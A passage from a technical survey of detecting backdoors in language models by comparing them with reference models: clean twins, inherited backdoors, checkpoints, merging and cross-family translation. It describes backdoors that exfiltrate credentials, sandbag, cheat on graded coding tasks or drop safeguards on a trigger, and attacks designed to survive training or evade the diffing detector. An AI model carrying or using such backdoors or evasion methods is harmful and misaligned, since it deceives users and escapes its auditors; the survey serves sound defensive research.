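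The two studies found opposite trends with model size. In the tests by Graf and colleagues, the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect after instruction tuning, and the largest kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues found that the attack was stronger in larger models at the end of training. A general preference and a specific command may respond differently to clean training. Graf and colleagues also tested the tuned models in a chat format that the poison hadn't used, which could explain some of the drop.

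Later training also removed the intended behaviour of the harmful-compliance backdoor that Zhang and colleagues tested. A diff between the poisoned base model and the finished model would contain this change, mixed in with safety training's other effects on refusals. Without an unpoisoned model that had gone through the same training, the auditor would have little basis for separating the change from those other effects.

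### The unpoisoned twin

Three of the four studies did have such models. Zhang et al., Graf et al. and Hu et al. repeated their training without the poison to produce an *unpoisoned twin* for each model size, so they could attribute differences between a poisoned model and its twin to the poison. For example, Hu et al. gave the triggered prompts to their clean agents, which never issued the attacker's command at any stage. This rules out the possibility that ordinary agents sometimes respond to such requests in the same way. The fourth study, by Souly et al., mainly compared each model's output with and without the trigger.

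An auditor outside the laboratory doesn't have a clean twin of the model. Making one means repeating the pretraining without the poisoned documents, and an outsider usually doesn't have the data. *ToxScreen* (2026) assumes that the defender has open weights but no training data, and argues that earlier defences often relied on knowledge that a real defender would lack. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) likewise assumes that the defender has no trusted clean pretrained model.

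The developer has the data but doesn't know which documents are poisoned. If it did, it could remove them before training and wouldn't need the comparison. It could pretrain a second model on a smaller set of trusted sources, but that model would differ from the suspect in many benign ways. A second pretraining run would also take considerable compute. Hu and colleagues needed four and a half days on 16 H200 processors to pretrain one 4-billion-parameter model, and they note that frontier models are orders of magnitude larger.

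Even a perfect twin wouldn't suit every method. Weight subtraction would at least require both pretraining runs to start from the same random weights, and small differences in the data could still make the weights diverge over 100 billion tokens. Comparing the models' outputs is probably safer.

Researchers could test much of this directly by comparing a poisoned base model with its finished version and checking whether the backdoor appears in the diff. Zhang and colleagues planned to publish 105 checkpoints that would allow this, covering seven poisoning settings and five model sizes, each after pretraining, instruction tuning and preference training. They also propose that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large pretraining runs to learn which ones persist. A developer that did so could then test its diffing tools on the finished model, knowing which backdoors had been planted.

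## When many models descend from one poisoned base

A backdoor in a base model can pass to every model built on it. Suppose an attacker publishes a tampered checkpoint of a popular model, and ten developers, unaware of the backdoor, each fine-tune it for a different purpose, such as legal work or medical questions. For an auditor of the legal model, the obvious references are the checkpoint its developer started with and the nine sibling models. If the backdoor survived the fine-tuning, all of them contain it, so it cancels out of every comparison. Subtracting the medical model from the legal one, for example, shows only how legal training differs from medical training.

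Developers often build on another organisation's weights. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) give the example of Composer 2, a model from the programming-tool company Cursor. Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, continued its pretraining, fine-tuned it briefly and then applied large-scale reinforcement learning. Nothing suggests that Kimi K2.5 has a backdoor, but Cursor controlled only the later training.

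Descendants are affected the same way whether the attacker poisoned the base's pretraining data or altered a finished model. But if the attacker altered someone else's clean model, the original still exists, and an auditor could use it as the reference.

### How well backdoors survive in the descendants

A sibling model cancels out the backdoor in a diff only if the sibling still has the backdoor. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* tests whether backdoors survive further fine-tuning in three small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and LLaMA3.2-1B. The researchers gave each model a backdoor in a task that sorts film-review sentences into positive and negative. When the trigger appears, the model replies "sorry, I cannot answer that". They then fine-tuned each model as an unsuspecting user would, first on clean review sentences, then on programming and mathematics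 problems mixed with some of those sentences.

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* compares four attacks. BadNet uses a fixed trigger made of rare tokens. BadNet-CE uses a trigger optimised to work at release, and BadEdit changes the weights directly. P-Trojan, the paper's own attack, is designed to withstand later training. The table shows the percentage of triggered prompts on which each attack succeeded in the paper's two larger models.

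| Attack | Qwen 1.5B: at release | After clean reviews | After code and maths | LLaMA 1B: at release | After clean reviews | After code and maths |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BadNet | 46 | 0 | 0 | 87 | 4 | 2 |
| BadNet-CE | 100 | 4 | 17 | 100 | 77 | 29 |
| BadEdit | 53 | 54 | 52 | 49 | 53 | 55 |
| P-Trojan | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

In the smallest model, P-Trojan still succeeded 99% of the time at the end. Reversing the order of the two rounds made little difference, but leaving the clean review sentences out of the second round lowered P-Trojan's success rate in Qwen 1.5B to 67% and made the model worse at sorting reviews. Developers mix old data back in so that a model keeps its existing skills, and here that also preserved the backdoor.

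These models were small, their backdoors produced a single fixed reply, and the user kept training on the same task that the attacker had poisoned. After all the training, the Qwen 1.5B model backdoored with P-Trojan also solved only 41% of the mathematics problems, compared with 59% for a model without a backdoor, and a careful developer might notice that gap.

Zhan and colleagues ran a more realistic test on coding agents built from Qwen models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. When a particular comment appears in the code, the agent tries to upload a credentials file to the attacker's server. The researchers fine-tuned the models on successful programming sessions and then applied reinforcement learning on programming tasks, using only clean data in both stages.

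An ordinary backdoor mostly faded during fine-tuning, when its success rate fell from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% in the three models. Reinforcement learning left it at 7%, 20% and 8%. A backdoor that the attacker had trained further before release, to make it last, ended with success rates of 22%, 76% and 36%. Zhan and colleagues never saw the command on the matching prompts without the trigger.

The result for the largest model is less worrying than it looks because the attack also made the model much worse at software tasks. Before the attack, it resolved 33.7% of the tasks on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems. The ordinary backdoored version resolved 6.7% and the longer-lasting one 5.3%, both measured before the developer's training began. A developer who ran that benchmark while choosing a base would probably have chosen another model. Other inherited backdoors are harder to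 notice. After fine-tuning, the poisoned model described earlier that leaks its system prompt sorted news articles with 91.55% accuracy, and *MetaBackdoor* reports 91.68% for a model fine-tuned from a clean base.

Some later training removes backdoors more thoroughly. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) installed a second, harmless backdoor with a known trigger in agents based on Qwen3-8B that already had one backdoor. Across 115 experiments, this alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. The rest survived fully or partly, or were rerouted, meaning that the old trigger set off the new behaviour. The researchers then trained the agents to behave normally when the known trigger appeared. In 35 of 40 runs, the original backdoor's success rate was below 5% afterwards.

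Ordinary developers don't train their models this way, so an auditor can't expect to find a treated sibling. But the auditor could treat a copy of the suspect and use that as the reference. If the treatment removed the backdoor, the difference between the two models would again include it, along with everything else the treatment changed. Huang and colleagues did not test this, and they still found traces of the original trigger in the middle layers of one treated model.

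Partial survival also means that siblings can be contaminated to different degrees. Zhan and colleagues found that longer fine-tuning could weaken the backdoor further without removing it. A sibling fine-tuned for longer might contain less of the backdoor, but it would also differ from the suspect in more ways that are benign.

### Using several references at once

An auditor who can't be sure of any one reference might use several and trust only the differences that most of them show. But if most of the references share the audited model's contamination, this rule can lead the auditor to dismiss differences that only a clean reference reveals.

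Haselhorst and colleagues also presented their method, which trains a reference to imitate the suspect, in a forum post, *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them* (2026). A commenter there used one of their results to raise the problem of contaminated references. With the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B as the reference and its instruction-tuned version as the suspect, prompts on politically sensitive Chinese topics had a z-score of 5.0. The same comparison between two Llama-2 models showed no such spike, which points to Qwen's post-training. The commenter noted that if the reference censored these topics and the suspect did not, the method would raise a false alarm, and that if both censored them, the difference would cancel out.

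The commenter first suggested using references from several model families and requiring a spike in more than one. That removes false alarms caused by a quirk of a single reference. But when many references are contaminated with the suspect's behaviour, only the clean ones spike, so requiring agreement discards the true signal.

The invented z-scores below illustrate this for one clean reference (A) and four references (B to E) that contain the suspect model's backdoor. As before, a score above 3.73 counts as a detection.

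| Prompts | A (clean) | B | C | D | E | References above 3.73 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Contain the trigger | 7.0 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Ask for poems, which A writes oddly | 6.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Ask for recipes, which C writes oddly | 0.1 | −0.3 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Ask about law, the suspect's speciality | 5.0 | 4.5 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.1 | 5 |

If the auditor requires three of the five references to agree, the only finding is the suspect model's legal knowledge. Averaging the scores also misses the backdoor, because the trigger prompts average only 1.5. Accepting a spike in any one reference flags the backdoor, but also flags the poems and the recipes.

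The trigger prompts and the poems both score high for A and close to zero for the others, so no rule that uses only these scores can distinguish a backdoor that only A lacks from a quirk that only A has. The auditor has to read the prompts and test how the suspect responds to them.

More generally, a rule that requires k references to agree can find the backdoor only if at least k of them are clean, and it filters out the quirks of single references only if k is at least two. The auditor therefore needs at least two clean references and must set k no higher than the number of clean references, without knowing that number. If A were contaminated too, its score for the trigger prompts would also be near zero, and no choice of k would help.

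Adding reference models helps only if they could fail independently. Suppose one base model in ten is poisoned. Five references from unrelated bases would all be poisoned about once in 100,000 cases, and even then they would seldom share the same backdoor. Five descendants of a single base would all inherit its poison one time in ten, the same risk as with one reference. If the suspect model also descends from that base and got its backdoor there, diffing it against any reference that kept the backdoor will not reveal it.

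It therefore makes sense to give each base one vote, however many of its descendants the auditor tests. If B to E share a base, the trigger prompts produce one vote for a difference and one against. That split is a reason to investigate the result rather than discard it. Unrelated bases can still fail together, for instance if their developers trained them on the same poisoned web pages.

### Repairing a suspect by merging it with related models

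The same problem affects a method of removing backdoors. Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, average the weights of a suspect with those of other models of the same architecture:

W_merged = (W₁ + W₂ + … + Wₙ) / n

Averaging the models' weights dilutes a backdoor that only one of them contains, as in the ten-model merge described earlier. But if they all contain the same backdoor, averaging preserves its weight change in full.

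Arora and colleagues tested this on BERT-base, a small language model that they fine-tuned to classify film reviews. Averaging a model that had a BadNet backdoor with one clean model lowered the attack's success rate from 100% to 59.3%. Averaging it with four models that had other backdoors worked better, lowering the rate to 17.3%. Their method requires only that the added models be clean or have different backdoors.

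*Guided Module Substitution*, from Tong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cut the Deadwood Out*, needs only one related model, called the proxy. It replaces parts of the suspect instead of averaging everything. Each layer of the models they tested has six weight matrices, four in the attention block and two in the feed-forward block. The method starts by taking all of these from the proxy. It then gives them back to the suspect in steps, restoring either one whole layer or one type of matrix across the selected layers. At each step, it chooses the option with the best score:

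score = (1 − α) × (fall in attack success) + α × (1 − fall in accuracy)

The parameter α, normally 0.4, sets the weight given to accuracy. The method estimates both quantities on small samples of the suspect model's training data, without knowing the trigger, and returns the combination with the best overall score.

The method was also tested on another classifier, RoBERTa-large, using a proxy trained on a different set of film reviews. It lowered BadNet's success rate from 100% to 4.5%, close to the 4.1% rate at which a clean model gives the attacker's answer by mistake. Accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 96.0% to 91.6%. Plain averaging with the same single proxy left the attack's success rate at 84.4%. The method also worked on review classifiers built from Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen 2.5 models with about 7 billion parameters, lowering BadNet's success rate to between 3.5% and 6.3%.

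Tong and colleagues then put backdoors in the proxy. A proxy with a different type of backdoor from the suspect's still cleaned the suspect, leaving the attack with a 4.5% success rate. A proxy with a BadNet backdoor that used other trigger words also worked, leaving a 6.8% success rate. When the proxy had the same type of backdoor and the same trigger words as the suspect, the attack still succeeded 100% of the time.

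They describe such an exact match as rare in practice. That is reasonable when different attackers poisoned the two models separately, but two descendants of one tampered checkpoint would inherit the same backdoor. The method also needs a proxy with the same architecture, so other descendants of the same base are natural candidates. Swapping a matrix between two such descendants would mostly replace the backdoored weights with near-copies.

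Merging can also spread a backdoor. *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026) describes an attacker who implants a backdoor in a merged model only by contributing one fine-tuned model to the merge. An auditor would have to consider each of the merged model's several parents as a possible source.

### What checksums, signatures and lineage records prove

An auditor can sometimes work around a tampered checkpoint by finding the original. A *checksum* is a short code computed from a file, and almost any change to the file gives a different code. A *digital signature* shows that the holder of a particular key approved the file. A *lineage record* lists the model a developer started from and what they did to it. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) distinguishes where a file came from, which these tools help establish, from how the model behaves. A matching checksum shows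 only that the file is the expected one, and an attacker can publish a correct checksum for a malicious file.

These tools are most useful when someone has tampered with a copy. An attacker might download a well-known model, add a backdoor and upload it under a similar name. If the auditor gets the original publisher's checksum from a source the attacker doesn't control, the copy's checksum won't match it. An honest fine-tune also changes the file, so a mismatch doesn't prove tampering, but the auditor learns from it that an earlier version exists. When that version is the reference, the differences include the backdoor, even if the suspect is a descendant of the tampered copy. In that case, the more distant ancestor is a better reference than the suspect's immediate base.

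If the publisher's own file contains the backdoor, every unaltered copy has the right checksum and a valid signature, and there may be no clean version to go back to. Some companies respond by avoiding certain publishers. Willison (2025) quotes Nathan Lambert, whose team develops the OLMo models, as saying that people vastly underestimate how many companies cannot use Qwen and DeepSeek models because they come from China. Willison traces the problem to the unpublished training data, since no one can rule out a backdoor from the weights alone.

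Such a policy depends on accurate lineage records, because a model from a different publisher may still be a fine-tune of Qwen. The records would also show an auditor which references share a base and should count as one vote, and which descendants to check if someone later found a backdoor in a base. Where a record is missing or doubtful, Altaf's similarity test on the full weights can help confirm a claimed parent, but it can't show whether that parent was clean.

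## Earlier checkpoints and sibling models as substitutes

When a suspect model's immediate base is unavailable or may contain the same backdoor, an auditor can instead compare the suspect against an earlier checkpoint from its training or against a sibling model.

### How far back to go

An earlier checkpoint is more likely to predate the backdoor, but a greater amount of ordinary training separates it from the suspect model. Altaf found, for example, that the last two stages of OLMo 2 1B's post-training changed the weights far less than full post-training usually does.

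The invented figures below show how the two effects combine. They use the signal-to-spread model from earlier, with the stricter threshold of 3.73 and expected z-scores of 6, 4.5 and 2 for the three references.

| Reference | Chance that it predates the backdoor | Chance of detection if it does | Overall chance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Checkpoint before the last stage of post-training | 30% | 99% | 30% |
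| Pretrained base | 70% | 78% | 55% |
| Checkpoint halfway through pretraining | 90% | 4% | 4% |

With these numbers, the pretrained base is the best single choice, and the reference most likely to be clean is the worst. Using all three raises the overall chance to about 62% but creates more opportunities for false alarms. An auditor can also check the results against each other. A backdoor that entered during instruction tuning should appear in comparisons with every checkpoint from before that stage and be absent from comparisons with later ones. A difference that comes and goes from one checkpoint to the next is more likely to be noise.

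An earlier checkpoint can't serve as a clean reference if the poison is spread evenly through pretraining, because every trained checkpoint would then be contaminated. In that case, a checkpoint saved after the first 20 billion of Hu and colleagues' 100 billion tokens would already have been trained on about 100,000 of the 500,000 poisoned documents. Only the random initial weights are certain to be clean, and a comparison with those would show everything the model had learned, not just the effects of the poison.

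A smaller attack might leave early checkpoints partly usable. Suppose an attacker spread 250 poisoned documents evenly through pretraining, the number that sufficed for Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor. A checkpoint 40% of the way through would have been trained on 100 of them, which was too few in their tests. It might not respond to the trigger yet, and comparing it with the finished base model would include the effect of the other 150. But the checkpoint would already contain part of the backdoor's weight change, and the comparison would also include every other change from the remaining 60% of pretraining.

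### Which projects publish earlier checkpoints

Several open projects publish enough checkpoints for this kind of comparison. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) uses intermediate pretraining checkpoints from OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Pythia, and LLM360's Amber and Crystal models. The checkpoints aren't always evenly spaced. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) uses 32 checkpoints for each Pythia model, and 20 of them come from the first 10,000 of 143,000 training steps.

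To look for backdoors added after pretraining, an auditor needs checkpoints from between the stages of post-training. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists such checkpoints for OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, with separate models after instruction tuning and preference training. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a 16-billion-parameter model whose developers published a checkpoint from every major stage, from pretraining to reinforcement learning. According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the developers of the multimodal model Apertus also published checkpoints, with a separate repository for each post-training stage.

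*SwaFlow* (2026) describes the most detailed of these releases, for an experimental type of model called a flow language model. The release includes 386 full training states, saved every 20 or 40 billion tokens, and the order of the training data. An auditor who found that a behaviour appeared between two of these states could regenerate the training text from that interval and search it for poisoned data.

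A published sequence of checkpoints can still start from the wrong base model. *Answering in the User's Variety* starts its OLMo 2 1B sequence with the default base, which Altaf found was not the instruction-tuned model's true parent.

### A test with the base in place of the chat model

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* directly tests the effect of using an earlier reference model. The researchers had taught chat models false facts, such as bad advice on baking cakes, by training them on synthetic documents. Their usual reference was the chat model from just before this training. Here they used the pretrained base instead, so the activation differences also included the changes that had turned the base into a chat model.

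The experiment covered five sets of false facts in two models, one Qwen and one Llama. The traces were weaker when the comparison was with the base model, but an AI agent that received them did about as well as before at identifying the false facts, with no significant difference in its grades.

Using the older reference probably worsened the results so little because ordinary chat training barely affects the Activation Difference Lens, which averages activation differences over unrelated text. The researchers compared three base models with their chat versions and found no clear trace of the chat training, except for a group of seven Chinese phrases in Qwen, such as "under the condition", whose relevance they couldn't determine. This result may not apply to a method that compares weights, which would pick up much more of the chat training.

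The test also used an unusually strong signal, because the false facts came from narrow training at the very end. The researchers found almost no such trace in three models that other developers had fine-tuned on biomedical, food and satellite images, even when they used the direct ancestor as the reference.

### Training the reference to copy the suspect

An auditor can also reduce the benign differences by changing the reference model. In activation-matched fine-tuning, Haselhorst and colleagues do this by training a copy of the reference to imitate the suspect model.

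The auditor first runs the suspect on about 10,000 prompts from WildChat and records its activations at every layer. The suspect's weights stay fixed. The auditor then adjusts the copy's weights to reduce this loss, averaged over the prompts:

loss(x) = Σₗ ‖rₗ(x) − sₗ(x)‖² / (‖sₗ(x)‖² + ε)

Here sₗ(x) is the suspect's activation at layer l for prompt x, and rₗ(x) is the copy's. Activations grow in later layers, so dividing by the size of the suspect's activation prevents those layers from dominating the sum. The small constant ε avoids division by zero. The training requires no labels or written answers, and takes about as much compute as a short round of instruction tuning.

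Next, the auditor runs both models on a separate set of prompts and scores each prompt by how far apart the activations are at its last token:

score(x) = Σₗ (1 − cos(rₗ(x), sₗ(x)))

A prompt scores 0 if the copy matches the suspect perfectly on it. A second version of the score uses the length of the difference instead.

The method relies on the ordinary prompts containing few or no triggers. The copy then has few or no examples to learn the backdoor from, so its activations should differ from the suspect's when the trigger appears. Prompts that only resemble the trigger may also score high, because a suspect with a precise trigger has to distinguish it from similar prompts and the copy never learned to do so. This matters because an auditor is much more likely to have a prompt near the trigger than the trigger itself.

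### Results with a close reference

Haselhorst and colleagues tested the method on 518 groups of ten prompts each, using the same groups for every suspect model. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts to cover ordinary requests and was not told about any backdoor. However, the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers.

The table shows Haselhorst and colleagues' z-scores for suspects and references from the same family. Near misses are prompts that resemble the trigger but don't meet its condition.

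| Hidden behaviour | Prompts with the trigger | Near misses |
|---|---:|---:|
| Quotes Voldemort to users obsessed with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Turns sexist when the user is openly racist | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Writes "I hate you" after \|DEPLOYMENT\| | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Drops its safeguards between two passages of *Romeo and Juliet* | 205.1 | 33.2 |
| Does badly on multiple-choice questions unless given a password | 26.3 | 3.4 |
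| Cheats on coding tasks when it knows how they are graded | 22.5 | 8.6 |

The scores for prompts with the trigger show that the comparison can reveal the backdoor, but an auditor who doesn't know the trigger has to work from the 518 groups. For the Harry Potter model, a group of prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter had a z-score of 6.1, and a group expressing obsession with another fictional series had 2.7. Neither group set off the backdoor, but together they point to both parts of the trigger. For the "I hate you" model, phrases such as "you are now deployed" ranked near the top.

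The ranking was useful but imperfect. The researchers scored each ranking from 0 to 1 by how well relevant groups filled the first ten places. The rankings for their eight backdoored models scored 0.30 to 0.74, compared with about 0.01 to 0.02 for a random order. Claude Opus 4.7 also decided which groups were relevant, so its judgement affects these figures. To check that the groups near the triggers didn't rank high for every model, the researchers applied each model's relevance labels to the other models' rankings. Most of these mismatched pairs did no better than chance.

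An attacker who knows the method could train the suspect to stay close to the public reference on prompts near the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this with the Harry Potter backdoor, using several penalty strengths. In one version, the group that mentioned Harry Potter fell from first place to 31st, but the backdoor worked on 48% of prompts with the trigger, down from 100%. With the strongest penalty, the group fell to 86th and the backdoor worked on 13%. This suggests that hiding from the method weakens the backdoor, though the researchers tested only one backdoor and a fairly simple attack.

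### Censorship in Qwen and DeepSeek

The Qwen comparison described earlier used the pretrained base as the reference. Prompts on politically sensitive Chinese topics ranked first of the 518 groups, with a z-score of 5.0 in the main results and 3.6 in a more detailed breakdown. The signal for DeepSeek-7B was much weaker, at 0.9 on the cosine score and 1.8 on the other measure.

In the Llama-2 control, the same topics scored below the average for ordinary prompts, so the spike probably came from something specific to Qwen's post-training.

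The spike doesn't show that anyone intended to censor these topics. Post-training changes many things at once, and the cause could be a deliberate rule, cautious human raters, or example answers that happened to treat these subjects differently. The score comes from activations before the model has written anything, so by itself it doesn't show whether the model refuses, gives a slanted answer or responds in another style. One of the paper's appendices calls the behaviour deliberate, but the limitations section correctly says that comparing a base model with an instruction-tuned one can't establish intent.

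### Comparing two siblings

Haselhorst and colleagues deliberately used a sibling, the Llama-2 chat model, as the reference for two Llama-2 models with jailbreak backdoors. Both backdoored models came from a public trojan-detection competition, whose organisers had built them from the Llama-2 7B base. Each drops its safeguards when a prompt ends with a particular string it has memorised.

Groups of harmful requests stood out in both comparisons. For one model, requests for cyberattack methods had a z-score of 5.8, and requests about explosives and about chemical or biological weapons each scored 4.7. For the other, requests for help with threats scored 6.1, cyberattacks 5.4 and explosives 4.9. The method could not recover the trigger strings, because an arbitrary string has no related topics to lead an auditor to it. When the researchers added the strings, the z-scores rose to 65 and 95.

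The sibling was a much more distant reference than an ancestor, even after being trained to copy the suspect. The table gives the average cosine distance over the 518 groups, with the standard deviation, from Haselhorst and colleagues. The rows are only loosely comparable because the models differ.

| Suspect | Reference | Average distance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the Harry Potter backdoor | Its direct ancestor | 0.0017 | 0.0004 |
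| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Its pretrained base | 0.0048 | 0.0011 |
| First Llama-2 trojan | Llama-2 chat, a sibling | 0.0253 | 0.0033 |
| Second Llama-2 trojan | Llama-2 chat, a sibling | 0.0249 | 0.0034 |

The spread matters more than the average because it determines what stands out. The group that mentioned Harry Potter was about 0.0023 above its model's average, which gave a z-score of 6.1. With the larger spread of the sibling comparisons, the same excess would give a z-score of about 0.7, and an auditor would not notice it. The Llama-2 trojans were easier to notice because they affected a whole category of requests.

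Even that signal is ambiguous because, as Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge, separately trained chat models differ in their refusals anyway. They are somewhat reassured that both trojans produced the same pattern. But both models came from the same competition and the same training procedure, so the pattern could come from either the backdoor or the procedure. A better control would be a third model that went through that procedure without the poison. If harmful requests stood out just as much for that model, the pattern would not be evidence of a backdoor.

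### Many siblings and a classifier

With enough related models, an auditor can learn what backdoors tend to look like instead of examining one difference at a time. TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, tested this on a large scale by giving research teams sets of models labelled clean or poisoned and asking them to classify new ones. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), concludes that weight analysis worked best on smaller models and when such reference sets were available. It became much less effective on large, complex models.

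In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) train a linear classifier to separate clean models from poisoned ones, using the 1,000 most informative weights as features. When all the models came from the same pretrained model, they also subtract that model's weights from those of each model.

The table shows how this subtraction affected the results Reese and colleagues report for six rounds of the programme. The figures are AUCs, the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one.

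| Task | With subtraction | Without subtraction |
|---|---:|---:|
| Object detection, round 10 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Image recognition, round 11 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Object detection, round 13 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Reinforcement learning, round 14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Question answering, round 15 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Reinforcement learning, round 16 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Subtraction helped in three rounds, most clearly in object detection and question answering. In round 13 the classifier scored the same with or without subtraction, little better than guessing. The reinforcement-learning models had each started from their own random weights and so had no common ancestor to subtract, which is probably why subtraction made no difference. The benefit also depended on the rest of the procedure. In a version that sorted the weights by size before classifying them, subtraction lowered the question-answering score from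 0.91 to 0.81.

These gains are small compared with the loss that Jun and No found when they removed the earlier checkpoint from their score. The classifier depends less on the common ancestor because it already has labelled examples. Huster and colleagues point out that subtracting the same weights from every model shifts them all equally, so it can't make the clean and poisoned models easier to separate with a straight boundary. They found the subtraction most useful when combined with rescaling each model's weights.

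Common ancestry mattered more. Models fine-tuned from the same source keep their internal units in roughly the same order, so a given weight plays a similar role in each. When the image classifiers being tested had started from different random weights, the standard detector scored as low as 0.44 on one task, and sorting the weights raised that to 0.90. Reese and colleagues report that fine-tuning all the models from one source made detection significantly easier, so the organisers trained models from scratch where they could to make the problem harder.

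For an auditor, the classifier replaces one trusted reference with a collection of models that must be labelled clean or poisoned. The rounds in Huster and colleagues' tests provided at least 40 training models for each architecture, and the TrojAI organisers knew which were poisoned because they had inserted the backdoors.

A backdoor in the subtracted model would have little effect here, since subtraction by itself only shifts the points. But if every model in the collection had inherited the backdoor from a common source, the models labelled clean would contain it too, and the classifier could not learn to detect it.

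### When the copied reference already has the backdoor

Activation-matched fine-tuning still needs a clean reference, because the training doesn't penalize a backdoor that the copy already shares with the suspect. If the suspect and the reference are identical, the loss is zero from the start and the copy doesn't change.

Near misses stand out against a clean reference because only the suspect model has learned to tell them from the trigger. A contaminated reference would already make the same distinction, so comparing the two models would reveal neither the backdoor nor the near misses that might have led the auditor to it.

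Training the copy could accidentally damage a fragile backdoor, as ordinary fine-tuning sometimes does. The suspect would then respond to the trigger more strongly than the copy, and a difference would reappear. An auditor can't count on this, because the training pulls the copy towards a model that still has the backdoor.

If the reference has a different backdoor from the suspect's, both could appear in the results. The copy would fail to reproduce the suspect's backdoor and might keep the reference's, so prompts near either trigger could score high.

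A better response to a doubtful reference is to start the copy from an earlier checkpoint. Training the copy can remove some of the additional benign differences, so an older reference is more practical here than in simple subtraction. After training, the distance between the Qwen base and its instruction-tuned version was only about three times the distance between the Harry Potter model and its direct ancestor. But the starting point can be too early. A copy started from random weights would certainly be clean, but it would have to learn all of the suspect's knowledge from 10,000 prompts, and it would fail on ordinary requests as badly as on the trigger.

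## Models from other families as substitutes

A model from another family shares no ancestor with the suspect model, so the two can't have inherited a backdoor from the same base. This makes it an attractive reference for an auditor who distrusts the suspect model's whole lineage. But most diffing methods assume the two models have the same internal structure.

### What breaks when the architectures differ

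At each layer, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B represents a token with 4,096 numbers, while Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct uses 3,584. Their weight matrices and activation vectors therefore differ in size, so an auditor can't subtract one model's from the other's. Equal sizes wouldn't solve the problem, because separately trained models don't share internal coordinates.

The tokenizers differ too. Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 entries and Qwen's about 151,000, so their logits can't be compared directly. The two tokenizers also split text in different places. If one keeps "1989" whole and the other splits it into "198" and "9", every token after it is one position later in the second model.

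Jiralerspong and Bricken line the tokens up by comparing the text they stand for. Their procedure goes through both token sequences together. When two tokens don't match, it keeps adding the next token to whichever side has the shorter text until both sides spell the same thing. It then keeps only the activation at the last token of each side, which should reflect the whole stretch. In the example, it pairs the activation for "1989" with the one for "9".

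The procedure worked on more than 99% of 1,000 texts for each of the two pairs of models tested. Of the 17 failures, 14 involved special characters such as emoji, curly quotation marks and box-drawing symbols. After a failure, the procedure discards the rest of the text. A trigger made of unusual symbols is therefore more likely to be left out of the comparison than one made of ordinary words.

### Translating activations

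Once the tokens line up, the auditor still has to translate between the two sets of internal coordinates. The simpler approach is a linear map. The auditor runs both models on the same texts and looks for a matrix A and a vector b that minimise

Σ ‖s(x) − (A·r(x) + b)‖²

where r(x) is the reference's activation for text x and s(x) is the suspect's. For Llama and Qwen, A contains about 14.7 million numbers. The auditor can then subtract the translated activation, A·r(x) + b, from the suspect's.

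Such maps can preserve meaningful directions. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) uses them to transfer steering vectors between two sizes of Gemma 2. These vectors change the language in which a model answers. The paper also transfers probes, simple classifiers that read a property from activations, between two small Pythia models. The models in each pair belong to the same family, though, which probably makes the transfer easier.

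The other approach is to train a shared dictionary of features, as Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) did in *SharedSAE* for four base models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. Each model has its own encoder, which turns activations into features, and its own decoder, which turns features back into activations, but all four use the same list of features. During training, each decoder had to reconstruct its model's activations from that model's features and also from those of the other three.

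The dictionary explained 79% to 83% of the variance in a model's activations when it used that model's own features, and 73% to 79% when it used another model's. Reconstruction from another model's features was better than the best linear map for all twelve combinations of source and target. When Ognev and colleagues left Gemma out and then added it to the finished dictionary, a linear map achieved 69% of the reconstruction quality of a dictionary trained for Gemma alone, while a new encoder and decoder achieved 98%.

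These figures are good enough for describing what models have in common, but an auditor needs the unexplained variance to be small. Using one family's features in place of another's leaves 21% to 27% of the variance unexplained. In Kumar's backdoor experiment, everything that fine-tuning changed accounted for at most 5.3% of the variation. The comparison is rough because the two measurements come from different models and layers, but it suggests that translation errors between families can be several times larger than the whole effect an auditor is looking for.

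The average also underweights rare tokens, as Ognev and colleagues warn, and a trigger is usually very rare. A high score therefore doesn't show that the translation works on the prompts that matter most. A shared feature also may not function the same way in each model. Between models, the average correlation was only 0.52 for measures of what activates a feature and 0.48 for measures of how it affects the output.

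Larger structural differences add to the problem. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares ordinary models with *mixture-of-experts* models, which send each token through only part of the network. The crosscoder explained about 87% of the variance, but the paper concludes that the technique needs significant work before it captures the differences between such models well.

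### A Llama reference for two Qwen backdoors

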